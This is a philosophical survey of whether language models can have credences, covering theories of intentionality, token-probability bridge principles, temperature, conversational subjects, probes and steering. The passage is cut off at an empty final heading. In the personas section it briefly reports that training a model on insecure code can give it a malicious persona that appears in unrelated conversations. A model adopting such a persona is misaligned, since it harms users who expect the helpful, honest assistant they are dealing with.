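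*Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) answers Searle with a theory by Ruth Millikan, which defines what a state is about without mentioning consciousness. The definition appeals to the state's function, which is roughly what earlier states of that kind did that explains why they survived. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this approach with toads, which have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Responding to such objects helped toads catch flies, so natural selection favoured these states. On this theory, the states therefore represent small, dark, moving objects.

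Another option is to reject the first step. When a fish flees from a whale, its brain state carries information that explains why it swims away. There may be no fact about whether the information concerns whales or undetached whale parts, and Kriegel allows that such a state could explain behaviour without really being about anything. A defender of the restricted thesis should be reluctant to say the same about machines. If a model's inner states are like the fish's in this way, they may explain its answers, but it will be hard to insist that they are credences in particular propositions.

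### What unconscious beliefs do and do not show

Psychologists explain a great deal by appealing to states that people are unaware of being in, which looks like direct evidence against Searle. In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore object that he never says why a link with consciousness should matter to what a state is about, any more than a link with "relative humidity or time of day". They also argue that some unconscious states might be essentially unconscious. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter and number of syllables. On a standard account, a representation of the word is active in your mind, but not enough to cross the threshold of consciousness. Once it crosses, its effects are very different, because you can say the word. If what a state does partly determines which kind of mental state it is, then perhaps no state that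 was below the threshold could have been the same state above it.

This is a problem for Searle's formulation, as Fodor and Lepore admit, but it does not show that credences can exist without consciousness. They imagine an "intentional zombie", a creature that has states about things but could never have a conscious state, and they find it plausible at first sight that no such creature could exist. Cognitive science does not need such creatures to be possible, because the unconscious states it describes all belong, as far as anyone knows, to people and animals that are conscious some of the time. The fact that people keep their beliefs during dreamless sleep therefore shows that a credence need not be conscious at every moment, but not that a system with no experiences at all could have one.

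The most useful part of Fodor and Lepore's paper for the restricted thesis is its distinction between what kind of attitude a mental state is, such as a belief, a doubt or a desire, and what that attitude is about. They think the kind depends at least partly on the state's causal role, so a state that did everything a conviction does would not be a doubt. They allow that what the attitude is about might depend on something else entirely. Their point about kinds extends naturally to degrees, as in the case of Ann and Ben, whose different degrees of confidence made them prefer different bets. Functionalism could therefore correctly explain what makes a state an 80% confidence even if something else helps to make it a confidence *in rain*.

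### Phenomenal intentionality

Philosophers who work on phenomenal intentionality think the something else is experience. The best known include Terence Horgan and John Tienson, and Kriegel has become one of the main defenders. They hold that some experiences are about things just because of what it is like to have them. If it looks to you as though there is a red ball on the left, your experience represents a red ball there without anyone having to interpret it. Other states, such as the beliefs of a sleeping person, get their content from their relations to experiences.

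Until recently, philosophers widely assumed that consciousness and aboutness were independent (Mendelovici and Bourget 2022, *Consciousness and Intentionality*). Those who reject this assumption differ in how much they claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, phenomenal intentionality theory can allow for merely possible states that are about things and have nothing to do with consciousness. Relatively few philosophers hold the strongest version, on which only experiences are about anything. Bourget (2010), in *Consciousness is underived intentionality*, claims that every state, actual or possible, that does not get its content from something else is a phenomenal state.

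On Bourget's view, a machine without experience could have at most derived credences, which would be about rain in something like the way the word "rain" is. We might give the machine's states their meaning, as we do with the word. The more modest versions cover only actual systems, so they do not show that a machine without experience could never have credences of its own. But they do apply to language models. If they are true and a language model has no experiences, its states either get their content from someone else's experiences or have no content.

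An obvious complaint against the view that a thought is an experience whose felt character determines what it is about is that the view is chauvinist. Lennon considers four forms of this complaint, including one based on unconscious thought in psychology, and argues that the view survives them all. Even if the defence succeeds for people, the complaint is hard to make on behalf of language models, because whether they have thoughts is the question in dispute.

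The positive argument comes from doubts about the alternatives. Woodward argues that functional roles inside the system cannot explain why our thoughts have the definite contents they do, and that adding relations to things outside the system gives our thoughts the wrong contents. He thinks both accounts fail because causal relations alone could never make one thing be about another. Functionalists can reasonably ask how a feeling could do this either, and Kriegel's dilemma for Searle applies to anyone who cannot answer. But the disagreement is still open, and the restricted thesis is less neutral about experience than it first appears, because attributing underived credences to a system without experiences requires rejecting at least the more ambitious forms of phenomenal intentionality.

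### Twin Earth

Woodward's doubt about purely internal roles has some support from philosophers who have no interest in experience. In 1975, Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, before anyone on either planet knows this chemistry, and has a double on Twin Earth who is exactly like him if we ignore the water in their bodies. Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and his double's refers to XYZ. Putnam drew a conclusion about the meanings of words, which other philosophers soon extended to thoughts.

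Suppose both men say they are 90% confident that there is water in a sealed barrel. Their brains are in the same state, and if brains compute, they are carrying out the same computation. But if the barrel contains H2O, Oscar is confident of something true and his double of something false, so their credences are in different propositions. If that is right, even a complete description of what happens inside their heads would not be enough to determine which proposition either of them is confident of.

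The same point applies to machines. Suppose two copies of a flood-warning program are connected to different gauges, one on the Severn and the other on the Trent. Neither program contains the name of a river. The two gauges send identical readings, and both programs store the number 0.8. If these numbers are credences, one is a credence that the Severn will flood and the other is a credence that the Trent will, although the two computations are the same.

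Functionalists can reply by widening the functional role. A narrow role includes a state's relations to the system's inputs, outputs and other inner states. A wide role also includes relations to things outside the system, such as the river that raises the float in the gauge and the town that receives the warning. The states of the two programs have the same narrow roles but different wide roles, as do the states of Oscar and his double. If credences are defined by their wide roles, Twin Earth is not an objection to functionalism.

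Computationalism needs a qualification. The computation can fix how strong a credence is and how it interacts with other credences, but the system's surroundings help to determine which proposition it is about. A perfect copy of a program in different surroundings will therefore not always have the same credences as the original, so running the right program is not enough by itself. This limit applies to brains as well as machines.

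One could avoid the qualification by saying that Oscar and his double share a narrower credence, perhaps that the barrel contains the clear stuff people drink around here. This would explain why they both reach for a cup. But we would not ordinarily report that credence, and researchers who say that a model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club* mean the actual David Fincher.

A wide role must also allow for mistakes. Millière and Buckner discuss a frog whose neural state is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent flies or bees, and the frog could never be wrong. Theories of this kind therefore appeal to what the state is *supposed* to respond to, which might depend on evolution, learning or, for some artefacts, the designer's intentions. The same applies to credences. Condensation on the float may raise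 the warning program's number, but the number is still supposed to track the river.

### Can a system learn about the world from text?

A flood-warning program has a gauge to measure the water, but a language model that has only processed text seems less connected to the world. Searle used his Chinese room to raise the worry that symbols might be connected only to other symbols, and Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Nobody could learn a first language from a dictionary alone, because each definition would only lead to more words.

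In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two people on separate islands send each other messages by cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can imitate one of them. Then the other person invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus will not understand the description, since it has never encountered the things the messages are about.

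Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about this octopus, but they do not think the problem prevents language models from representing the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes states in a model, so a causal chain connects cats to those states, though it is longer than in our case. A representation also need not be caused by what it represents. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the storm and the barometer's reading. And a clever enough reader of text might form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce it, just as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see.

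They also describe experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on GPT-3, which was trained on text alone. Patel and Pavlick showed the model small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples of how to name its position. Even when the examples covered only north and east, the model could name positions to the south and west. Given examples of numerical codes for reds, it could also predict the codes for blues. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how directions relate to one another and how colours do, so a few examples were enough for it to apply the whole set of words to something new.

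This is impressive, but GPT-3 adapted just as easily when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual names no longer fitted. Knowing how the directions are related therefore does not settle which one is north, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure may have to be combined with something else to determine what a state represents. That could include contact with the world through text. Many current models also process images, so even if the objection worked, it would apply only to models that process text alone.

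Another well-known objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which learn to predict words rather than to represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein answer, much as Keeling and colleagues do for reasoning, that representing the world may be a good way of predicting words. Still, if what a state represents depends on its function, training that rewards only correct predictions of text may not give any state the function of tracking facts such as who directed a film. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, as Millière and Buckner report, that later training can supply this function. When human raters prefer accurate answers, training keeps certain inner states because they help make the answers accurate. On this view, having a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to represent the world.

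### Do the outputs mean anything?

Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, defends a simpler account of how a language model's words can refer to things in the world, at least for names and words for natural kinds. On Saul Kripke's causal theory, a name refers to someone because a chain of speakers links it to an original naming. Each speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speakers they learned it from, and Koch assumes that language models have no intentions. But he argues that the intention matters only because it ensures continuity. People need it because they could otherwise give a name they have heard to a pet, whereas developers build models to go on using words as the training texts use them, so the models' design ensures continuity without intentions.

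Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this kind of view. They begin with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge her statement false, even if everyone around her can see what the object is and thinks she is talking about sports equipment. So her intention helps determine what her words mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this point to all words, since any sounds or marks could in principle mean anything. They conclude that a sentence has no meaning unless someone produces it with suitable intentions and beliefs. These may be implicit, as they usually are in people, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think language models lack even implicit ones.

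One of their reasons is that a model encodes the letters "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the initial vector. The layers then adjust it to its context, so "bat" can have quite different vectors after "cave" and after "cricket". Another reason is that the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the network shows that its vectors stand for language. But nothing in a neuron shows whether its signals began in an eye or an ear, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot see.

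Their most interesting argument imagines a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistical patterns in its texts were also the same, a model trained on them would end up with the same internal numbers as one trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that models are not sensitive to what words mean. This is very close to the case of Oscar and his double, whose brains were the same although their words referred to different liquids. We did not conclude that Oscar's thoughts were about nothing. In both cases, what is inside the system does not determine what its states are about, and someone who appeals to wide roles already accepts this.

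Hattiangadi and Schoubye can explain why a chatbot's answers are useful even if, as they hold, the chatbot is not a competent speaker. If an ant happened to trace "A bat is stuck in the window" in the sand, we would naturally read it as a sentence, though the ant has said nothing. They think we treat chatbots similarly, pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer, and that we often learn something true by doing so. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because the ant's trail has no connection with bats or windows, whereas a chatbot's answer depends on a vast number of sentences written by people who knew about such things.

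Whether a model's outputs have meaning is a different question from whether it has credences. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who knows no French could read French sentences aloud phonetically. We could argue about whether the sentences meant anything when that person said them, but nobody would doubt that the person had beliefs. So a model might have credences even if all its outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the outputs are meaningless partly from the premise that models have no suitable attitudes. That premise would count against credences, but the conclusion can't support it, because the argument already assumes it. Koch's account, in turn, doesn't show that models have credences. If the name "Fincher" can refer to Fincher without any intention on the model's part, the model can print a true sentence about him and have no opinion on the matter.

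A model can have a credence about Fincher only if some inner state of the model is about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a case from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen in which Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so Lucy comes to have a false belief about Peano, and her only connection with him is through text. Suppose a model has a state that traces back to Fincher through what people wrote about him, and that training kept this state because it helped the model answer correctly. It is hard to see why the state should be any less about Fincher than Lucy's belief is about Peano. Whether it is a degree of confidence depends on what else it does.

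## Which states of a language model could be its credences?

Suppose a model has an inner state about Fincher. To find out how confident it is that he directed *Fight Club*, we could use the percentage it reports, the spread of its answers when we repeat the question, the probabilities it assigns to words like "Yes", or a pattern in its internal activity. These can give different numbers, and not all of them could be credences. A report, for example, is a piece of text, whereas a pattern of activity is a physical state that can affect what the model does next.

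*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) distinguishes a model's credence from the methods for estimating it. Researchers usually judge these methods by calibration, but good calibration doesn't show that a method has found a credence. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, a program that prints "60%" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives the same figure for easy questions and blind guesses.

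### Reports and repeated answers

Keeling and Street distrust single reports because the sampling program picks the model's words at random. If "75%" was only one of several figures the model could have given, the report's accuracy is partly luck. Repeating the question helps, because if nearly all of a hundred reports fall between 93% and 97%, the model at least has a stable tendency to report about 95%. People's reports may vary in much the same way. But the model's tendency is evidence of a credence only if the two are connected. Matta and colleagues point out that reports are useful only if the model can introspect accurately and put the result into words.

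Counting answers does not rely on introspection. Suppose a hundred trials produce 40 answers of Fincher, 35 of Coppola and 25 of Tarantino. To infer that the model's credences are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, we have to assume that the model gives each answer at a rate equal to its confidence in that answer. Matta and colleagues call this assumption sampling faithfulness, and say that researchers usually make it without stating it.

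It is strange to assume that a rational agent answers in proportion to its credences. Someone who has a credence of 0.4 in "Fincher" and credences of 0.35 and 0.25 in two other answers, and who wants to be right, should say "Fincher" every time, and can expect to be right 40% of the time. Answering in proportion to the credences would lower this to 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 34.5%. So a model could give the same answer in every trial and still be very unsure. A model could also vary its answers while being sure of one. If people often write a particular wrong answer to a quiz question, a model trained to predict text should sometimes produce it, however sure the model is of the right one.

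### From token probabilities to credences

Since a model's answers vary according to its token probabilities, we might do better to look at those probabilities directly. But credences are in propositions, not tokens, so we need a bridge principle, a rule for determining a model's credences from its token probabilities.

Suppose we ask a model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and it assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Yes", 0.1 to "yes", 0.2 to "No", 0.1 to "probably" and 0.1 to all other tokens together. Let A be the total for tokens that affirm the proposition and D the total for tokens that deny it, so that A is 0.6 and D is 0.2. Keeling and Street consider three principles:

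| Bridge principle | Credence in the proposition | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | P("Yes") | 0.5 |
| Additive | A | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Normalised | A / (A + D) | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 |

They reject all three. The simple principle counts "Yes" but not "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", which mean the same thing here. The additive principle corrects this, but models also give some probability to irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke". In our example, the additive principle gives a credence of 0.6 that Fincher directed the film and 0.2 that he didn't, and the missing 0.2 need not reflect any doubt about whether he did.

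The normalised principle excludes irrelevant tokens because they do not express an attitude to the proposition, but it also excludes "probably" and "unlikely", which do. Suppose another model gives a probability of 0.95 to "unlikely", 0.04 to "Yes" and 0.01 to "No". Under the normalised principle, its credence is 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.8, even though it will almost always answer "unlikely".

Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the degree of confidence that the word expresses. We could assign a credence of 1 to "Yes", 0.7 to "probably" and 0 to "No", and take an average weighted by the model's probability for each word. For the first model this gives (0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.9, or about 0.74. But the value of 0.7 is our own choice, and people often say "yes" when they are only 90% sure.

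Even a rule that solved this problem would have to deal with paraphrases. A model may give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and it would be arbitrary to say that only one of these questions reveals its credence. We could average over many wordings, but we would need a reason to think the average is the credence.

### The temperature setting

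Token probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature, which the user can choose. It enters into softmax, the formula that turns the model's scores for tokens, called logits, into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / (e^(x₁/T) + e^(x₂/T) + … + e^(x_N/T))

Here xₖ is the logit of token *k*, pₖ is its probability, N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T is the temperature. Higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly and so make the text less predictable. If "Yes" has a logit of 2, "No" has a logit of 0 and we ignore all other tokens, the results are:

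| Temperature | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) = 0.98 |
| 1 | e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 |
| 2 | e / (e + 1) = 0.73 |

A user can therefore make the same model look nearly certain or fairly doubtful without changing anything it has learned. Limiting which tokens the program can sample also changes how often each answer appears when the question is repeated. In top-k sampling, the program chooses from only the *k* most probable tokens. If *k* is 2 in our earlier example, only "Yes" and "No" remain, and about 71% of the answers will be "Yes". In top-p sampling, the program chooses from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold *p*. If *p* is 0.4, only "Yes" remains, so every answer will be "Yes".

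Keeling and Street suggest that the training temperature, usually 1, may be privileged. Training corrects the model's errors by comparing its probabilities at that temperature with the tokens that came next. If developers had trained the model at a temperature of 2, it would have needed logits of 4 and 0 to give "Yes" the same probability of 0.88. So the logits have no fixed meaning apart from the training temperature. For similar reasons, Keeling and Street recommend sampling from the whole vocabulary.

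This is a good reason to treat 0.88 as the model's estimate of the probability that "Yes" comes next. It is a weaker reason to treat 0.88 as the model's confidence about Fincher, because the estimate was trained to match what people write. It is weaker still for a chatbot, because later training shifts the probabilities toward answers that human raters prefer. Researchers also do not always sample at the training temperature, which is 1. Matta and colleagues sample at 0.5, and answer frequencies at the two temperatures cannot both match a model's credences unless the model is certain or evenly divided between some of the answers.

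Perhaps temperature affects only how the model expresses a credence, as caution affects how much a person will bet. When just two tokens matter, a bigger gap between their logits means a higher probability for the leading one at any given temperature. We could therefore use the gap to judge which of two propositions the model is more confident of, even if we couldn't use it to assign an exact credence such as 0.88.

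### Building credence out of assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are more optimistic about token probabilities, at least for models that have beliefs. They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas falsely imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant is not a defect. The inner states of a purely predictive model are defective only if they lead to bad predictions, and a false but simple picture of the world might predict text very well. If human raters then reward truthful answers, the model's states can acquire the further purpose of being true, and so become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that raters can reward only what they themselves take to be true.

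For models with beliefs, they define credence using what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. We ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the responses that assent to p, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more". If we call this total as(p), and the total for responses that dissent ds(p), the model's credence is:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

This is essentially the normalised principle extended to longer answers, and it would give 0.75 in our first example. Hofweber and colleagues leave out phrases like "it is doubtful" because they think a model's statements about its own confidence ought to match its credence, and we could not check for a match if those statements had helped determine the credence.

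That seems reasonable for "I'm quite sure he did", which we can divide into an assent and a comment on the speaker's confidence. It works less well for the model that almost always answers "unlikely". Hofweber and colleagues could say that this model has a credence of 0.8 and describes it badly. But that figure depends on two answers the model hardly ever gives, and it is hard to see why they are better evidence of its opinion than its usual answer.

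Hofweber and colleagues' definition does not require a model's credences to be coherent. A model might have a credence of 0.75 that Fincher directed the film and 0.45 that he did not. Hofweber and colleagues would say that this model has credences but is irrational, and they can explain what is wrong with it. A model's inaccuracy can be measured by taking the difference between each credence and the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false), squaring the differences and adding them up. A lower total is better. If Fincher did direct the film, the model's total is 0.25² + 0.45², or 0.265, and if he didn't, it is 0.75² + 0.55², or 0.865. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35 would have given 0.245 and 0.845, which is better in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that incoherent credences can always be improved in this way, whatever the facts are, so a model that aims at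 the truth has a reason to be coherent.

The definition has two limits that matter to a functionalist. It covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, so it gives the wrong result for a model that lies. It also gives a number for one question at one time, without a rule for how that number should change with evidence. Hofweber and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model, but a user who pastes the film's credits into a conversation has arguably provided some.

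### Realisers and mere evidence

A realiser of a credence has to be a state of the system that plays the credence's role. The fact that 40 answers out of 100 were "Fincher" cannot be one, because it is a fact about a hundred separate runs and affects none of them. A reported percentage can have effects, since the program adds it to the text that the model processes next. For example, a model that has just printed "20%" may well hedge in its next sentence. But the report then works like a note to oneself, and it doesn't explain what made the model write 20% rather than 90%.

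Token probabilities are a more serious candidate, because the model computes them and they lead directly to its answer. But they do very little else. The probability of "Yes" as an answer to this question exists only while the model is answering it, so it cannot influence whether *Fight Club* appears when a user asks for a list of Fincher's films instead. A person's confidence would affect both answers. Token probabilities therefore seem more like the nerve signals that make someone say "yes" than like the confidence behind the word. The figure of 0.75 is even further from being a realiser, because a researcher calculates it by adding and dividing probabilities that the model never combines in this way.

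The best candidates occur earlier in the computation. A pattern of activity in the middle layers could affect many different answers and could exist whether or not anyone had asked about the model's confidence. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, persist when it is not running, so they might realise its standing credences, like those of a sleeping person, while activity realises the credences it is using at the moment.

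Finding information about Fincher in either place would not be enough. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, tracks in the snow carry information about local wildlife, but the snow knows nothing. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones using a model's activity shows that the activity carries information about truth. Keeling and Street add that even a belief-like representation of truth might not be a credence, which would have to link a proposition to a degree of confidence. A probe's score of 0.8 for a sentence could reflect how well the probe separates true sentences from false ones rather than how sure the model is.

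Chalmers has proposed a research programme that would log a system's attitudes over time, according to The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*. In his example, the system has the goal of winning a chess game, judges with a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. To log that credence, researchers would have to identify a proposition, an attitude to it and a degree, and show that together with the goal they explain the move. Finding that the concept of winning is active would not be enough. Chalmers accepts that a complete log is practically impossible, but a functionalist would need only a few reliable entries to show that a model has some credences.

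### Whose credence would it be?

Suppose a user pastes a fake list of credits naming another director into one conversation, and the model begins to doubt that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. At the same moment, in another conversation, the same model is almost certain that he did. If both credences belong to the trained network, it doubts a claim while being almost certain of it. There is no conflict if each conversation has its own subject, an idea Goldstein and Levinstein suggested in response to the worry about unstable goals.

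Chalmers argues that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step inherits the conversation history from the one before. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his reasons for rejecting the alternatives. He rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and because it behaves too differently across conversations for us to attribute a coherent set of beliefs to it. He also rules out any particular piece of hardware, since data centres in New York and Texas may produce consecutive replies in one conversation, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. He compares threads to the separate work and home selves that share one human body in the television series *Severance*.

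According to the abstract in the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers holds that the things we talk to have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition, on which a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Chalmers offers this as a way to talk about what a model seems to think without first settling whether it really thinks anything, not as a theory of belief.

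We could define a quasi-credence in the same way, and many language models would have them. But Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and says that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has some. Block's machine, which stores every conversation, would have a great many. A quasi-credence needs no particular inner state, so having one does not satisfy the restricted thesis, which requires a realiser. If researchers attribute credences to models literally, as Keeling and Street argue, they do not mean quasi-credences either.

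Congdon also doubts that quasi-beliefs are much use when a single prompt can reverse them. If a user tells a chatbot to play a villain, it will immediately seem to believe different things. For a functionalist, whether its credences have changed depends on what has changed inside the model. An actor who plays a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat but would still book a flight round the world. Likewise, if only the model's words change, its credences may have stayed the same.

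Others doubt that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to have opinions. Jonathan Birch argues that successive steps of a language model share little more than a transcript and weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each step also uses stored results from earlier steps. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction after 100 tokens uses 64,000 links to earlier positions, each of which carries 128 numbers. When another model, Claude, wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began and guided the words leading up to "rabbit". A credence could persist in the same way, affecting later words without appearing in the text.

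When a service changes models in the middle of a conversation, the new model receives the transcript but has to build its own internal states from it. If the first model was 80% confident of something, the second might be only 50% confident, despite having no new evidence. On Chalmers's view, a single thread has then changed its credence for no reason. Beckmann and Butlin say instead that one mind has replaced another. Functionalists should accept that a credence can survive a change of realiser, such as the replacement of neurons by chips. But something has to carry the credence over, and the transcript may not contain enough information to do so.

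Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that mental states belong to personas, which are stable characters with their own beliefs and values. Chatbots have a default persona, the helpful assistant, but training a model on something as narrow as insecure code can give it a malicious persona that shows up in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that a model's internal pattern for marking claims as true or false can depend on the persona, but playing a historical figure such as Darwin seems to leave this pattern largely intact. If so, a model playing Darwin keeps its own credences, as an actor does, while a change of persona may change some of them.

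Still, people can change character and remain the same person. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his brain, but we normally think that he survived the accident. When a persona changes during a conversation, the new one has access to what the model computed under the old one. Beckmann and Butlin admit that this is a real problem for the view that a new mind has appeared. For credences, this access seems a strong reason to favour the conversation as the owner, because evidence from before the change can still affect answers after it.

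If each conversation has its own subject, asking a question in a hundred separate conversations is like polling a hundred people. In an ordinary poll where 40 people answer "Fincher", those 40 might be certain of it and the other 60 certain of something else. The hundred conversations, however, all start from the same weights and prompt, and differ only in which tokens the program happens to pick. The poll therefore measures a tendency that they all had at the start. This tendency is a credence only if the state behind it also plays the rest of a credence's role.

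## Does any state of a language model play the role of a credence?

To play the full role of a credence, a state would have to respond to evidence, fit with the model's other credences and help determine what the model does. Researchers can look for such a state inside the model, or they can test whether a single degree of confidence would explain the model's answers. By 2026 they had tried both, and the results at first seem to contradict each other.

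### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend examining a language model's internal states. We can measure people's confidence by offering them bets or by paying them more for more accurate forecasts, but a language model cannot receive the money and may not want it. However, researchers can read every number in the network, change any of them and rerun the model from exactly the same starting point, which nobody can do with a brain.

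They propose four criteria for a belief-like state, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The last column of the table compares these criteria with the role of a credence.

| Criterion | What it requires | Part of a credence's role |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model ought to know | Responding to evidence, but only indirectly |
| Coherence | Logically related claims get values that fit together, and rewording a claim makes little difference | Fitting with other credences |
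| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works for many subjects | None |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to work out what to write | Guiding action |

Accuracy alone does not show that a state plays the role of a credence. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very good at telling true statements from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements containing "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were apparently detecting something that usually accompanies truth in simple sentences. Coherence is not enough either, because a state could be fairly coherent while tracking another property with much the same logical structure as truth, such as being believed by most Westerners.

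The uniformity criterion mainly helps researchers, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge. A model might store its confidence about cities in one place and its confidence about medicines in another. Its credences would then be harder to find, but a functionalist would not object as long as the two stores worked together.

Use is the most important criterion for a mentalist, who thinks credences help cause behaviour. Suppose a model, asked whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activity so that the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" shifts towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state.

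The criteria apply to a model at a single time, so they do not cover how its beliefs should change, which matters a great deal for credences. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately set that question aside, partly because methods for measuring such changes are still undeveloped. A model with a fixed, accurate label for each of a million facts could meet all four criteria without revising anything.

### Probes and steering

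In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream (the series of vectors that the model's layers adjust) and on single attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens).

A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds the results. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the probe's weights are 2 and −1. The vector (3, 1) then gets a score of 5, which might mean "true", and (1, 3) gets −1, which might mean "false". The weights also give a direction in which to push the model's activity while it runs, a technique called steering. If we subtract (2, −1) from (3, 1), we get (1, 2), and the score falls from 5 to 0.

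The activity of large models distinguished truth from falsehood well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did afterwards. Probes trained on varied material found directions that stayed consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Results were particularly good for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results overall support attributing propositional attitudes to language models on some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal form of functionalism.

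The steering result is the first evidence a mentalist would want, because it shows that the state affects the model's behaviour. But not every change in behaviour is one that a belief would produce. If pushing a model's activity in some direction only made it more likely to write "true", we would have found a way to influence its choice of words. And even if the state works like a belief, it may not come in degrees.

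Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked for degrees of belief. They trained probes on 12 models to estimate the probability that a statement is true, false or neither. They then measured how well each belief holds up alongside other claims that the model does not reject. A model might give the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. They therefore probed sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is the belief and x is one of the other claims. If the probability of the Oslo statement stayed above a threshold for 70 of 100 such claims, the belief's stability would be 0.7.

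To see whether stability affected behaviour, they paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stabilities, then challenged the models three times, as a user who disagrees would. On average, the less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was clearly greater than zero in only 11. So the way a model's inner states fit together seems to help predict its behaviour a little better than their strength alone does. But this is only a correlation, and it does not show that the models respond to evidence, since a user who merely disagrees has provided very little.

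### Networks that track hidden states

Much smaller transformers (the type of network used in language models) trained on artificial data provide a clearer example of updating. The data came from hidden Markov processes, in which a system moves at random between hidden states and produces visible symbols.

Suppose a machine is in state A or state B. It prints "1" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. After each symbol, it has a 10% chance of switching to the other state. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a "1" should become 80% confident that the machine was in A. Because the machine may have switched since then, the observer should be 74% confident that it is in A now (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The probability that the next symbol is "1" is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64.

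In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the symbols from processes of this kind. They found that a linear calculation on the network's activity could recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the hidden states. This worked even for processes where the possible sets of probabilities form a fractal. The recovered probabilities also contained information about symbols much further ahead than the next one.

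This is good evidence that a network trained only to predict tokens can represent more than the probabilities of tokens. In our example, 0.74 is about the machine and 0.64 is about the next symbol. The numbers change with each piece of evidence and come close to those that probability theory requires, but they still fall short of being credences in the full sense. Recovering a number from a network does not show that the network uses it, and these networks do nothing except predict the next symbol. We also can't assume that a chatbot represents who directed a film the way a tiny network represents one of a few hidden states.

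### Predicting choices from one hidden number

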